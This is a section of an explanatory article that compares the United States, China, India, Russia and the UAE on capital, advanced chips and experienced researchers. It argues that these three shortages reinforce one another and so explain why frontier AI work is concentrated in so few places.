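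### Capital, chips or people?

Each of these could explain why so few places do frontier work. The four countries lack different things, so comparing them allows a rough test of the explanations.

| Country | Capital for labs | Advanced chips | Experienced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Plentiful | Plentiful | Many |
| China | Growing, but much less | Restricted | Many |
| India | Little | Can buy them | Few at home |
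| Russia | Very little | Blocked | Few |

Chinese labs have fewer good chips and less money than US labs, and both are consistent with China's lag of several months. A shortage of people or electricity does not explain the lag. China is slightly ahead in conference papers, and Yu (2026) writes in *China's Approach to AI* that it has twice the energy capacity of the United States.

India is far behind China because it lacks experienced people at home and investors willing to pay for a very large model. Access to chips does not explain the gap, since Indian companies can buy Nvidia's best products and Chinese companies cannot. India has capital, but Reliance and Adani prefer to build data centres, which can earn rent whichever lab wins.

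The experience of the United Arab Emirates suggests that money alone is not enough to produce frontier models. Its state-backed fund MGX had the money to help launch Stargate, and the country has trained its own Falcon models. But The Economist counts only about 28 leading researchers there, and none of the frontier models discussed so far comes from the country.

Russia lacks chips, specialists and investors like DeepSeek's, so its case does not show which of the three matters most. Ending the sanctions would let Sber buy chips, but it would not bring back the specialists who left or create such investors.

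The three shortages also make each other worse. Researchers can learn to manage a training run on 100,000 chips only where someone owns that many, and investors pay most for teams that have already done it. This favours the American labs that started early, and it probably explains more than any single shortage does. DeepSeek is unusual because High-Flyer bought chips early, which let Liang give new graduates experience they would otherwise have had to seek abroad.
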